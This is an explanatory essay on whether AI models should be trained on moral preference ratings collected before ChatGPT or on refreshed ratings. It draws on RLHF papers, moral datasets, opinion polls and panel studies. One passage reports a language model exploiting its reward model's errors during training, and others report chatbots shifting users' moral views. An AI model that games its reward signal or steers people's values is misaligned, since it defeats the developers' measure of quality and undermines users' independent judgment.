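# Pre-AI Preference Data versus Refreshed Rater Judgments in Training AI on Moral Questions

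## How moral ratings train a model, and why their date matters

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Some of these judgments concern moral questions, such as when a lie is excusable or how much grown children owe their parents. Developers pay or ask people, called raters, to make these judgments, and the records of their choices are called preference data.

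Frozen preference data are judgments collected before chatbots came into wide use, which is usually dated to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They cannot reflect the influence of chatbots, but they preserve the moral opinions of one period. Refreshed data are judgments that developers periodically collect from current raters. They follow changes in opinion, but many current raters use chatbots, and so do the people around them. A developer who wants a model to handle moral questions well has to decide how far to rely on each.

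The example here is a woman who asks a chatbot whether it is acceptable to refuse to take in her father, who can no longer live alone. Her brothers expect her to do it, and she does not want to.

### From a rater's choice to a model's answer

Suppose a woman asks a language model whether she must take in her father, who needs care, and the model drafts two answers. Answer A is that she may refuse but should help find him other care. Answer B is that she owes him this care and should take him in. A rater reads both and picks one. The record usually holds the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the rater's reasons. The choice also shows only which of the two answers the rater preferred. A rater who dislikes both still picks one, and might have preferred a third answer, never shown, in which the woman's brothers share the work.

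Developers collect many choices from raters because one reveals little. To build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They used the contractors' rankings of answers to some 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score that predicts what raters would prefer.

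The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives it in this form:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose answer A. Scores of 1.20 for A and 0.35 for B fit this result, because the gap is 0.85 and 1 / (1 + e^−0.85) is about 0.70. Scores of 11.20 and 10.35 would fit equally well. Only the gap matters, so a score on its own does not measure how good an answer is.

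Training finds the gap by minimising a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer each rater chose. If the gap is zero, the average penalty over the 100 raters is 0.69. At a gap of 0.85 it falls to 0.61. At a gap of 2 it rises to 0.73, because the model now gives too little probability to B, which 30 raters chose. The gap therefore settles near 0.85, which reflects how these raters were divided. The reward model is normally a language model with a changed output layer, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen, for instance about a stepfather or an aunt.

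In the last stage, the reward model replaces the raters. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic did this for an early assistant. They subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted from its starting behaviour, but gave it a weight of only 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary.

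Under that weak penalty, the language model gets the highest reward on a divided moral question by giving answer A every time, even though the reward model reflects a 70–30 split. If training reached the mathematical optimum, answer B would almost disappear, although 30 raters in 100 preferred it. Real training stops far short of that optimum, and an answer can set out both views, but training still pushes toward the majority's answer. A modest shift among raters, from 45 to 55 per cent preferring an answer, therefore reverses which answer training favours.

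### Ratings without an answer key

Developers don't need raters' opinions for arithmetic and much computer code. They can pair a correct solution with a wrong one, label the correct one as chosen, and use a program to check the result. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert describes preferences as what developers turn to when there is no right answer. Somebody can show that raters got a sum wrong, but the only way to check their judgment of what the daughter owes her father is with more human judgment, whether from other raters, from philosophers or from the same raters on a later day.

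The ratings are used both to train the model and to judge whether the training worked. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT mainly by having their own labelers rate its answers, though they also tested it with labelers who had produced no training data. When opinions shift among raters in general, the training target and the test shift together, so the test results may not reveal the change.

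The ratings reflect the preferences of the people hired to give them, not those of humanity as a whole. The InstructGPT labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one person to limit costs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, working under particular instructions in a paid job. Adding raters would not make the ratings neutral because, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooled comparisons yield one score that depends on whom the developer sampled and how the method combined their choices.

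The standard method also assumes that each choice is a noisy reading of a fixed underlying preference, so that with enough readings the noise averages out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain when this fails. They hypothesise that distressing work conditions change how raters judge, and they propose a test but have not measured the effect. Their statistical argument applies to any common cause. Errors in different directions cancel, but a shift that many raters share survives the averaging and enters the reward model. The date of the ratings matters because conversations with chatbots could cause such a shift. If these conversations moved five raters in every hundred from answer B to answer A, raising support for A from 70 to 75 per cent, a sample of 100,000 would estimate the 75 per cent more precisely than a sample of 100, but it would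 not correct the shift.

### What the date changes

South Korean surveys show how much can depend on the year. In 2007, 52.6 per cent of respondents agreed that children should support their parents and 24.3 per cent disagreed. In the survey that the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs released in March 2026, covering 7,300 households, only 20.63 per cent agreed that this was the children's sole responsibility and 47.59 per cent disagreed, according to Asia Business Daily's *Who Should Care for Aging Parents?*

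As an illustration, we can treat those respondents as raters of the daughter's question, leaving out the neutral ones and assuming that everyone who disagreed would choose answer A. In 2007 about 32 per cent would have chosen A, which gives a Bradley-Terry gap of −0.77. The recent figures give about 70 per cent and a gap of +0.84, so the same formula, question and answers now push the model the opposite way. The conversion is crude, because someone can deny that children carry the whole duty and still think this daughter wrong to refuse. A real rater would also see her full story. But a reward model fitted to the 2007 answers could not reflect the change in the majority view.

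The Korean series also shows that moral opinion can change without AI. Disagreement overtook agreement in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT, and by 2016 agreement was already in the 30s. A developer who discarded every change in opinion as possible AI influence would discard many changes that had other causes. Still, freezing the data in 2022 would have missed little on this question at first, because most of the change had already happened. The error from freezing depends on how far opinion moves after the cut-off, and it grows as the data age.

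Some judgments age much more slowly, even on the same subject. *The transition of eldercare responsibility and traditional filial piety concepts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses Chinese surveys from 2006 to 2017. The share of people who thought offspring should carry the main responsibility for eldercare fell between 2010 and 2017. Yet the average score on a filial piety scale (7 to 49, covering gratitude, respect and support for parents) was 37.46 in 2006 and 37.86 in 2017, so on average people's general views of what children owe their parents seem to have changed little. Old ratings on whether the daughter should be grateful to her father might therefore still be usable even where old ratings on whether she must house him are out of date.

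### Circularity

Refreshing seems the obvious remedy for ageing preference data. Developers have long been able to do it, but their aim has been to improve their models, and keeping up with moral change is at most a by-product. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they could repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons and retraining as often as they liked. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and language models roughly every week, then collected more crowdworker ratings on the new versions. They did this to get better data and better models, and crowdworkers did prefer the results. Lambert gives the same engineering reason in general terms, explaining that a reward model learns most reliably from comparisons between answers written by the current model or a close relative.

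But refreshed judgments may reflect the model's own influence. Treating them as independent evidence of what people value is circular if the model, or an earlier version of it, helped produce them. In the example of the 100 raters, 70 choose answer A in the first round, so the trained model tends to tell people that they may refuse. Over the next year, five of the 30 who preferred B discuss such questions with the chatbot and switch to A. In the second round 75 choose A, the gap rises from 0.85 to 1.10, and the developer interprets the result as growing public support, even though the model trained on the first round's ratings helped cause the increase.

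*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes double counting by both users and developers. Users treat the model as an outside source of advice, though it has learned from people like them. Developers, in turn, treat preference data as independent of the model, which has been advising the people who supply the data.

The 75 choices can't be treated as 75 independent pieces of evidence, but this does not mean that the five raters are wrong or insincere. A chatbot may have given them a good argument, and people have always changed their moral views by talking to others.

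A model can also influence later ratings without changing anyone's opinions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that training the model can change which comparisons come next. If the model almost never writes answer B, raters will be comparing two versions of answer A, and support for B will go unrecorded even if every rater's view stays the same.

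How much this matters depends on whether models lean in some direction and whether people follow them. There is evidence of a lean in cases close to the daughter's. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for users from ten countries. One dilemma concerned an eldest child whose family expects them to care for ageing parents. On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. For Nigeria the difference was 1.85 points, while for Japan the advice was less individualist than the surveys. The comparison is rough, because other language models scored the advice and each dilemma was matched to a single survey item, which for the eldest child was about obedience. Still, Claude and GPT-5.4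 leaned by almost the same amount, so a developer may not avoid circularity by recruiting raters who use only a competitor's chatbot.

Experiments can test whether people follow a model's moral judgments. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that models programmed with moral views change people's own, and *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) finds that talking with language models shifts people's priorities toward personal focus, though only temporarily.

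Korean opinion on the daughter's question was moving away from the view that the duty is the children's alone long before chatbots arrived, and an individualist lean in chatbot advice would push it further in that direction. If agreement falls to 15 per cent in the next survey, no one could tell from that figure alone how much of the drop would have happened without chatbots. Frozen data avoid this problem because no chatbot had advised those raters, but they also miss the drop entirely.

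### Two routes to value lock-in

The larger worry behind both choices is value lock-in. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" for a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or disappear. In value lock-in, the dominant set consists of values, and people would find it very hard to revise them. This is dangerous even if the values were not bad at the start, because a society that later found them mistaken would have few people left to argue for anything else.

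A model trained on frozen data can slow moral change by repeating old opinions. If a Korean developer trained a model on opinions from 2007 and millions of people consulted it for decades, it would keep telling daughters to take their fathers in. People who had begun to doubt this duty would get the same answer whenever they asked for advice, and some would go back to accepting it.

Refreshing the data lets the model's values change, but the model's own leanings can influence how they change. A model that slightly favours answer A shifts a few people toward A, the next round of ratings shows more support for A, and the next model favours it more strongly. Because each round uses new human ratings, people seem to have consented to each shift. Whether this ends in lock-in depends on how far people trust the model, how strongly the model learns from their ratings, and how much they hear from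 other sources.

The problem with frozen data is also easier to notice, because an ordinary opinion survey can show a growing gap between the model's answers and current opinion. With refreshed data, the same survey may show close agreement because the public has moved toward the model. To detect that shift, a researcher would need to compare current public opinion with a baseline, such as judgments from before chatbots or from people who seldom use them.

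## What pre-AI moral data contains and what training on it fixes in place

Researchers gathered tens of millions of moral judgments between 2016 and 2022 and published many of them, so part of a pre-chatbot baseline already exists. A developer who wants frozen data would start with these collections, which differ a good deal in who gave the judgments and what question they answered.

### Who judged what

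The largest collection comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. It showed visitors a driverless car that could not stop in time and asked which of two groups it should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each label records which group the visitor chose, but not why. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and whether they were crossing legally. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old, although this preference was much weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Visitors chose to take part, and only 492,921 completed the optional survey about matters such as age, income and religion.

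Judgments about everyday life come largely from Reddit. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, collected 32,766 anecdotes posted between November 2018 and April 2019 on the forum *Am I the Asshole?*, where the poster describes a quarrel and strangers reply with a verdict. A program extracted 626,714 verdicts and sorted them into five classes: the poster is in the wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or the story lacks information. The median anecdote has eight verdicts. The dataset keeps the full count for each anecdote, so it shows where opinion was split. Lourie and colleagues also paid raters to choose the less ethical action in each of 10,000 pairs, with at least five raters per pair.

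*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) draws 104,000 one-line situations from post titles on the same forum, titles from a confessions forum, headlines from the advice column Dear Abby and sentences from short stories. Only 137 paid raters annotated them. They wrote one to five rules of thumb for each situation, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old, and produced about 292,000 in total, such as "It's good to care for the elderly". They also labelled the rules on 12 dimensions, including how good or bad the action is, how many people would probably agree, and whether it is legal where the rater lives.

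*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Raters in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the scenarios, often in near-identical pairs. In one pair, Eric sees a man running for the lift. He holds the door with his foot in one version and presses the button to close it in the other. The team wanted only clear cases, so it had other raters relabel the examples and threw out those with low agreement.

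In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) merged Social Chemistry with parts of ETHICS and Scruples and two other datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank. They used it to train Delphi, a model that takes a description of an action and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". The Norm Bank holds 1,670,620 examples but far fewer separate human judgments. About 87 per cent of the examples derive from Social Chemistry. Jiang and colleagues turned its rules into questions, added context and produced negated versions, making about five examples per rule. Most of the examples therefore go back to the same 137 raters.

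### What the cut-off date protects

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi by training a general language model to reproduce the raters' verdicts. On new examples, Delphi matched the raters 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3. The test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the 92.8 per cent figure measures agreement with these particular raters.

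None of the raters in the Moral Machine, Social Chemistry, Scruples or ETHICS had used ChatGPT, but some other data collected before its release did involve AI models. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's early assistant and chose between its replies. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi+, an improved version of their model Delphi, on 78,131 extra queries from users of their public demo. They showed annotators Delphi's verdict on each query and asked them to correct it if it was wrong. An annotator with no firm view could easily leave the verdict unchanged, and it then entered the new training data as a human judgment.

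Researchers can also take their time checking a frozen set and reuse it afterwards. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for such audits. A small neural network finds recurring differences between paired answers, and a regression estimates which differences predict the rater's choice. In the data from Bai and colleagues, an answer that gave direct advice won about 7 percentage points more often than one that asked clarifying questions. A reward model trained on those choices would tend to favour answers that told the daughter what to do before finding out more about her family. In votes from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, refusing the user's request cut an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, and the winner was often toxic. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, which raised a safety score by 37 per cent without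 reducing general performance. The LMArena votes date from the chatbot era, but the same audit works on older sets.

### What it fixes in place

Training on such a set also carries over the limits of the people who made it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi mainly reflects the moral expectations of the 21st-century United States. In Social Chemistry, 94 per cent of raters had lived in the country for ten or more years and 89 per cent identified as white. Delphi returned "it's normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where people consider it unclean.

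The raters' own lives also matter for the daughter's question. In Social Chemistry, 47 per cent of raters considered themselves middle class and 41 per cent working class, so few were well-off. About 85 per cent were between 21 and 49, and 63 per cent had no children. Probably few had yet faced her choice, and even fewer had been the parent in that situation.

Each set also preserves the assumptions of its period. Jiang and colleagues give the example of smoking in enclosed spaces, which was once normal in much of the world. Raters of that time would have called it acceptable, and a model trained on their answers would continue to do so. Social Chemistry's legality labels go out of date when the law changes. Even so, the standard approach is to collect people's moral preferences only once, as Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Moral Change or Noise?*.

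The researchers' choice of questions narrows the data further. In the Moral Machine every death is certain, while a real car would have to weigh probabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and this omission would distort a reward model if a developer turned their examples into preference pairs. The 70–30 split on the daughter's question gave a gap of 0.85. When all 100 raters choose answer A, training keeps widening the gap because the penalty keeps falling, from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. The reward model therefore learns very large gaps on settled questions and gets no divided ones from which to learn a small gap. If it later gives a lopsided score to an answer about mercy killing, that score results from the selection of cases and is not evidence of public opinion.

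Some moral questions could hardly have come up in pre-AI data. The daughter arranging care for her father might wonder whether it is wrong to leave him with an AI companion that calls itself his friend on evenings when she cannot visit. A husband might hide a long romance with a chatbot from his wife. Few people posted such stories in 2018, and the closest cases in the old datasets involve pets, pen friends and affairs between people. A reward model trained on those datasets will still score any answer to these questions, with no indication that the score is a guess.

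Small changes in wording can change a model's answer. Delphi returned "okay" for practising the drums at 12:15 and "rude" for 12:30. It returned "cruel" for torturing a cat in secret, but "okay" for torturing a cat if others don't see it. Even a sensible rule may not settle a related question. "It's good to care for the elderly" does not establish that a daughter does wrong by refusing to take her father in, because people often call an act good without thinking it a duty. A developer who turned that rule into a preference for the answer that she must take him in would be adding a judgment the rater never made.

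### Where newer influence gets in

Freezing the ratings in 2022 does not keep out every kind of AI influence, because social networks had already used recommender systems for years to select what each user saw. The Moral Machine itself spread through social networks. Awad and colleagues describe it as a viral platform, and it invited visitors to share their results. It also showed visitors how their choices compared with the average after every 13 dilemmas, so people who carried on may have judged with that average in mind. Nobody recorded what the raters' feeds had shown them, so the feeds' effect on the ratings cannot be removed. This influence is less troubling than chatbot influence in one respect, because the feeds did not pass on the leanings of the chatbot that a developer now wants to train, so the circularity described earlier does not arise.

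A reward model fitted to old answers also becomes less reliable as the models it scores improve. Movva and colleagues point out that preference data can measure a preference only on points where the two answers differ. Suppose one answer to the daughter in an old set refuses to discuss family matters and the other gives clumsy advice. Raters pick the advice, and the reward model learns that refusing is bad. A newer model writes two fluent answers that both mention the brothers and differ only in how much weight they give to the father's wishes. The old data has no pairs that differ in this way, so the reward model may score the new answers by length or tone instead.

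Bai and colleagues found that this kind of failure can begin within a single round of training. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against only one of them. At first the two reward models gave similar scores. Later the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model had begun to exploit its errors. Both halves came from the same raters and period, so answers from a model several generations newer would probably cause more trouble. The errors can be odd. Delphi, for example, rated genocide "wrong" but genocide that creates jobs "okay", apparently because creating jobs usually appears in descriptions of good actions. Fixing such errors requires comparisons of the new model's own answers, which only current raters can make.

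Frozen ratings also do not change the earlier stages of training, when the base model learns from an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. A base model built in 2026 will normally have learned from recent text, including arguments about AI companions and a good deal of writing by chatbots. Ratings from 2019 can adjust such a model, but they cannot give it the outlook of 2019. To do that, researchers would also have to restrict the text, as some have done with historical writing.

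### Which training stage sets the stance

How much old ratings can affect a model depends on when it acquires its positions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through the two stages that normally come after the base model. These are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation, in which it learns from chosen and rejected answers. At intervals, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the replies as supportive, neutral or opposed. They checked a sample of 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92 per cent.

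The models' positions moved early in fine-tuning, and the direction depended on the example answers. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of a neutral reply on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of the training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, became more supportive, by 0.15. These shifts match the training data, in which about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

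Preference optimisation then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular preference sets, including the data from Bai and colleagues, with three training algorithms. PPO trains against a reward model, while DPO and SimPO learn directly from the pairs. With the other set, the probability of a supportive reply on abortion rose by 0.05 under PPO, 0.07 under DPO and 0.11 under SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which is fair for most of their results but slightly understates the shift on climate change, where SimPO raised support by 0.27.

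The main reason is that the chosen and rejected answers in both sets usually took the same position and differed in style, so the choices carried little information about values. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. DPO now raised support on immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were chosen, but it moved the model only part of the way when the opposing answers were chosen. PPO still changed almost nothing because it penalizes drift from the fine-tuned model. A weaker penalty allowed more movement, which matters here because Bai and colleagues used a very weak one.

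An ordinary preference set, frozen or refreshed, may therefore have little effect on a model's moral positions. Pairs built from the moral datasets would have more, since one answer could condemn an act that the other excuses, but they would still have to counteract the fine-tuning answers. Language models wrote those answers in both of the experiment's fine-tuning sets, so a developer who used only ratings from 2019 or earlier could still produce a model that learned its positions from a chatbot. The experiment covered models of three to eight billion parameters and public controversies, so it is unclear how far the result holds for much larger models or for personal dilemmas like the daughter's. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern for the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

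### The value-lock objection

Critics objected to static training data before ChatGPT existed. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used the term "value-lock" for the danger that a model trained on older text will keep reproducing its less inclusive language after social movements have changed how people talk about one another. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) similarly argued that a model that treats a family as a married man and woman with children leaves out everyone who lives differently, and that wide use of the model could make that norm harder to change.

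Both works were mainly about training text, but the dispute over Delphi was about moral ratings. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat and colleagues argued that a model which generates moral judgments cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. Jiang and colleagues answered that Delphi only describes common opinion, and they compared it to the World Values Survey, which reports moral views in many countries without endorsing them. The comparison suits a researcher who reads Delphi's output as data better than it suits the public demo, which received more than four million queries. A survey reports how many people in each country hold each view, whereas Delphi gave its users one verdict without showing how opinion was divided. Jiang and colleagues accepted that people might treat such a system as a moral authority, and they opposed using it for real decisions.

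Defenders of old data can also reply that a known, dated bias is easier to correct than an unknown one. Delphi offers some support. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, each paired with 213 social groups, and counted every denial of a right as an error. The error rate was 1.3 per cent overall and 6.07 per cent for groups defined by wealth or social position, such as homeless people. After the extra training that produced Delphi+, these rates fell to 0.68 and 2.02 per cent, though the rate for religious groups rose from 0.22 to 0.44 per cent. The Declaration gave the team a standard from outside the data, so they could see which verdicts were wrong and collect new judgments on those subjects.

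The defence is weaker where the bias is only partly known. Jiang and colleagues could find no demographic information on the raters behind ETHICS or Scruples, so a developer cannot say whose views to add. The defence is weaker still for moral change, because no declaration lists the 2019 judgments that people have since abandoned. The developer knows all 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry date from 2020 or earlier, but has to find out which ones people no longer accept. The direct way is to ask people now, many of whom use chatbots.

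## How fast moral judgments change, and how much of the change is noise

How soon a developer has to collect new rater judgments depends on the moral question. In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later the view had become so rare that the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, dropped the question, as Kiley and Vaisey note in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). Other moral opinions have hardly changed in a generation.

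### Issues that moved and issues that did not

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans each May since 2001 whether each behaviour on a list is morally acceptable or morally wrong. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* reviews the results up to 2025. The table gives the percentage who called each behaviour acceptable.

| Behaviour | 2001 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
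| Gay or lesbian relations | 40 | 64 |
| Polygamy | 7 | 21 |
| Death penalty | 63 | 56 |
| Gambling | 63 | 63 |
| Married people having an affair | 7 | 8 |
| Cloning humans | 7 | 8 |

A developer could still use 2001 ratings of adultery, but 2001 ratings of gay relations would train a model toward a view most Americans no longer hold. Support for legal same-sex marriage rose even more, from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022 (Gallup, 2026).

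Comparing only the first and last figures in a series can miss changes in between. Acceptance of gambling reached 71 per cent in 2020 and 2022, then fell back to 63 in 2025 and to 57 in 2026. Acceptance of gay and lesbian relations also peaked at 71 per cent in 2022, and was 62 per cent in May 2026. It had risen by about one and a half points a year from 2001 to 2022, so a developer who extended that trend would have expected 77 per cent by 2026. Ratings from 2017, when the figure was 63 per cent, match current opinion better than ratings from 2022 do.

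Most of the reversal happened among Republicans. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent in 2026, while support among Democrats stayed at 87 per cent. A rater pool recruited only from Democrats would have shown no change.

Opinion on other issues may be reversing too. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of the 20 behaviours in the May 2026 poll dropped by six to nine points in a single year. Acceptance of birth control fell from 90 to 83 per cent, the lowest since Gallup added it in 2012.

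Changes of that size are close to what chance can produce. Gallup asks about 750 people about each behaviour, with a margin of error of 5 points either way. Both years in a comparison have this error, so the margin on the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. Acceptance of gay relations fell by about that much, from 71 per cent in 2022 to 64 in 2023. The drop looks real because the next three readings were 64, 64 and 62. There are no later readings yet for the 2026 drops. Chance alone would push about one behaviour in 20 past the margin in a typical year. Five falling together is more than that, but some may still rise again.

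Training pushes a model toward the majority's answer, so the age of the ratings matters most where opinion is almost evenly split. Among people who answered "acceptable" or "wrong", opinion on gay relations corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of −0.28 in 2001, +1.04 in 2022 and +0.63 in 2026. Ratings from 2022 overstate today's support, but the majority answer is the same. Opinion on abortion is closer, with 49 per cent calling it acceptable in 2026 and 41 per cent calling it wrong. Americans are almost evenly divided on doctor-assisted suicide and medical testing on animals, so a shift of a few points could reverse the answer that training favours.

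### Changed minds and new generations

Opinion in a population can move because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Panel surveys can separate these causes because they interview the same people repeatedly, unlike Gallup's polls, which use a new sample each year.

Kiley and Vaisey used panels from the General Social Survey, which interviewed each participant three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They compared two accounts of how people answer. In the "active updating" account, a person who changes an answer keeps the new one until something else moves them, so the latest answer is the best guide to the next. In the "settled dispositions" account, a person has a stable leaning, formed before the survey began, and strays from it only temporarily. The best guide is then the average of the earlier answers.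 One equation covers both:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's answers in the three interviews, and α is a constant. β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the share of that prediction that comes from the second interview. φ is 0.5 if leanings are settled, because both earlier answers are then equally informative, and rises toward 1 if people update.

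For most of the 183 questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. When asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion, 257 of 2,259 people gave a different answer in the second interview than in the first. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, would give the new answer again in the third interview. The actual number was 147, so only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, showed signs of lasting change. A researcher with only the first two interviews might have reported that 11 per cent had changed their minds.

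That question showed more change than average. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions, and no question showed lasting change in more than 5 per cent of people. Gay rights were the main exception among moral issues. All six questions on the subject showed updating, which they connect to the intense public attention and political leaders' changing positions in those years.

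One of their questions, whether ageing parents should live with their children, is close to the daughter's. Lasting change on this question was more common among people over 30 than among younger people. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that some subjects do not become pressing until later in life, so young people have no clear opinion on them. A rater who judged the daughter's case at 25 might give a different and more settled answer at 50, after caring for a parent.

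*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) repeated the analysis with a different statistical method, testing each question in each panel separately. Settled dispositions fitted the data better in 71 per cent of the 536 tests and active updating in 16 per cent. The rest were inconclusive.

Both studies cover only four years per person, and if everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the equation captures that movement in the constant α and not in φ. This matters for marijuana, where Kiley and Vaisey attribute the recent change mainly to generational replacement. *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2026) reports that support for legalisation rose from roughly 35 per cent in 2006 to nearly 60 per cent in less than ten years. If one adult in 60 is new each year, a sixth of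 all adults are new after ten years. Even if every newcomer favoured legalisation and everyone they replaced had opposed it, support would have risen by only about 17 points, so many people must have changed their minds. Keskintürk and colleagues found that the panel answers fit a small shift among many people about as well as a complete switch by a few.

The main challenge to the settled account, Lersch's *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (2023), used six longer-running panels from five countries and 428 measures of attitudes and values. It found that adults keep changing in lasting ways, although the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people, and that answers also fluctuate substantially from year to year. A later reply by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*,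 argued that the two sides had mostly disagreed about whether change exists when they should have measured its size. Across 609 questions, it found that change was common but usually small, and it put Lersch's average at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If opinions followed a bell curve with half the people on each side of a question, and everyone moved that far in the same direction, about three people in a hundred would cross the middle.

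The cause of a change affects how often to refresh the data and whom to ask. Suppose again that one adult in 60 is new each year, and that newcomers are 30 points more accepting of some behaviour than the people they replace. Acceptance then rises by half a point a year, and would take about 14 years to exceed the 7-point margin of a poll of Gallup's size. Annual refreshing on such an issue would mostly collect noise. The developer would also have to recruit young raters, because asking the original raters again would miss the change completely.

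On issues where people are changing their minds, the original raters are the right people to ask again, and they should be asked sooner. At the average pace of change in views on gay relations before 2022, a poll of that size would detect the change in about five years, and the reversal after 2022 was faster. But Kiley and Vaisey argue that only a few issues at a time get enough public attention for opinion to change like this. A developer could follow many issues with ordinary opinion polls and pay for new ratings only where opinion is changing.

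### The same rater, asked again

Panel interviews two years apart cannot show whether a person who gives a different answer has reconsidered or was never sure. Keswani and colleagues tested this over days by showing people pairs of imaginary kidney patients and asking which one should get the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts about the patient, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents, years of life the transplant would add, and past violent crimes.

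Of the 1,410 participants, the analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five. The sessions were about two days apart on average, and each contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the position of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise them. In the two easiest pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four favoured each.

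Keswani and colleagues call a change of answer to the same pair "response instability". They measured it as how often a person departed from their own most common answer, which averaged 6 to 20 per cent depending on the pair. People were less consistent on pairs they found hard and when they weighed more of the facts, and slightly less consistent when they took longer to decide. Carelessness alone would not produce that pattern, since a careless rater would be as erratic on easy pairs as on hard ones.

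"Model instability" is how much the rule behind a person's answers changes between sessions. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the choices from the eight facts. They then ran the models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs and measured how often the predictions agreed, after allowing for agreement by chance. Someone who put waiting time first on Monday and dependents first on Thursday would have low agreement. Agreement fell only slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

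Some model instability must come from response instability. Each model estimates the weights of eight facts from only sixty answers, so a few erratic answers would make a person with fixed principles appear to follow somewhat different rules in different sessions. The two kinds of stability had a correlation of 0.65. But erratic answers at a constant rate would not make the models drift further apart over time, so the small fall in agreement is some evidence of real change within about a week.

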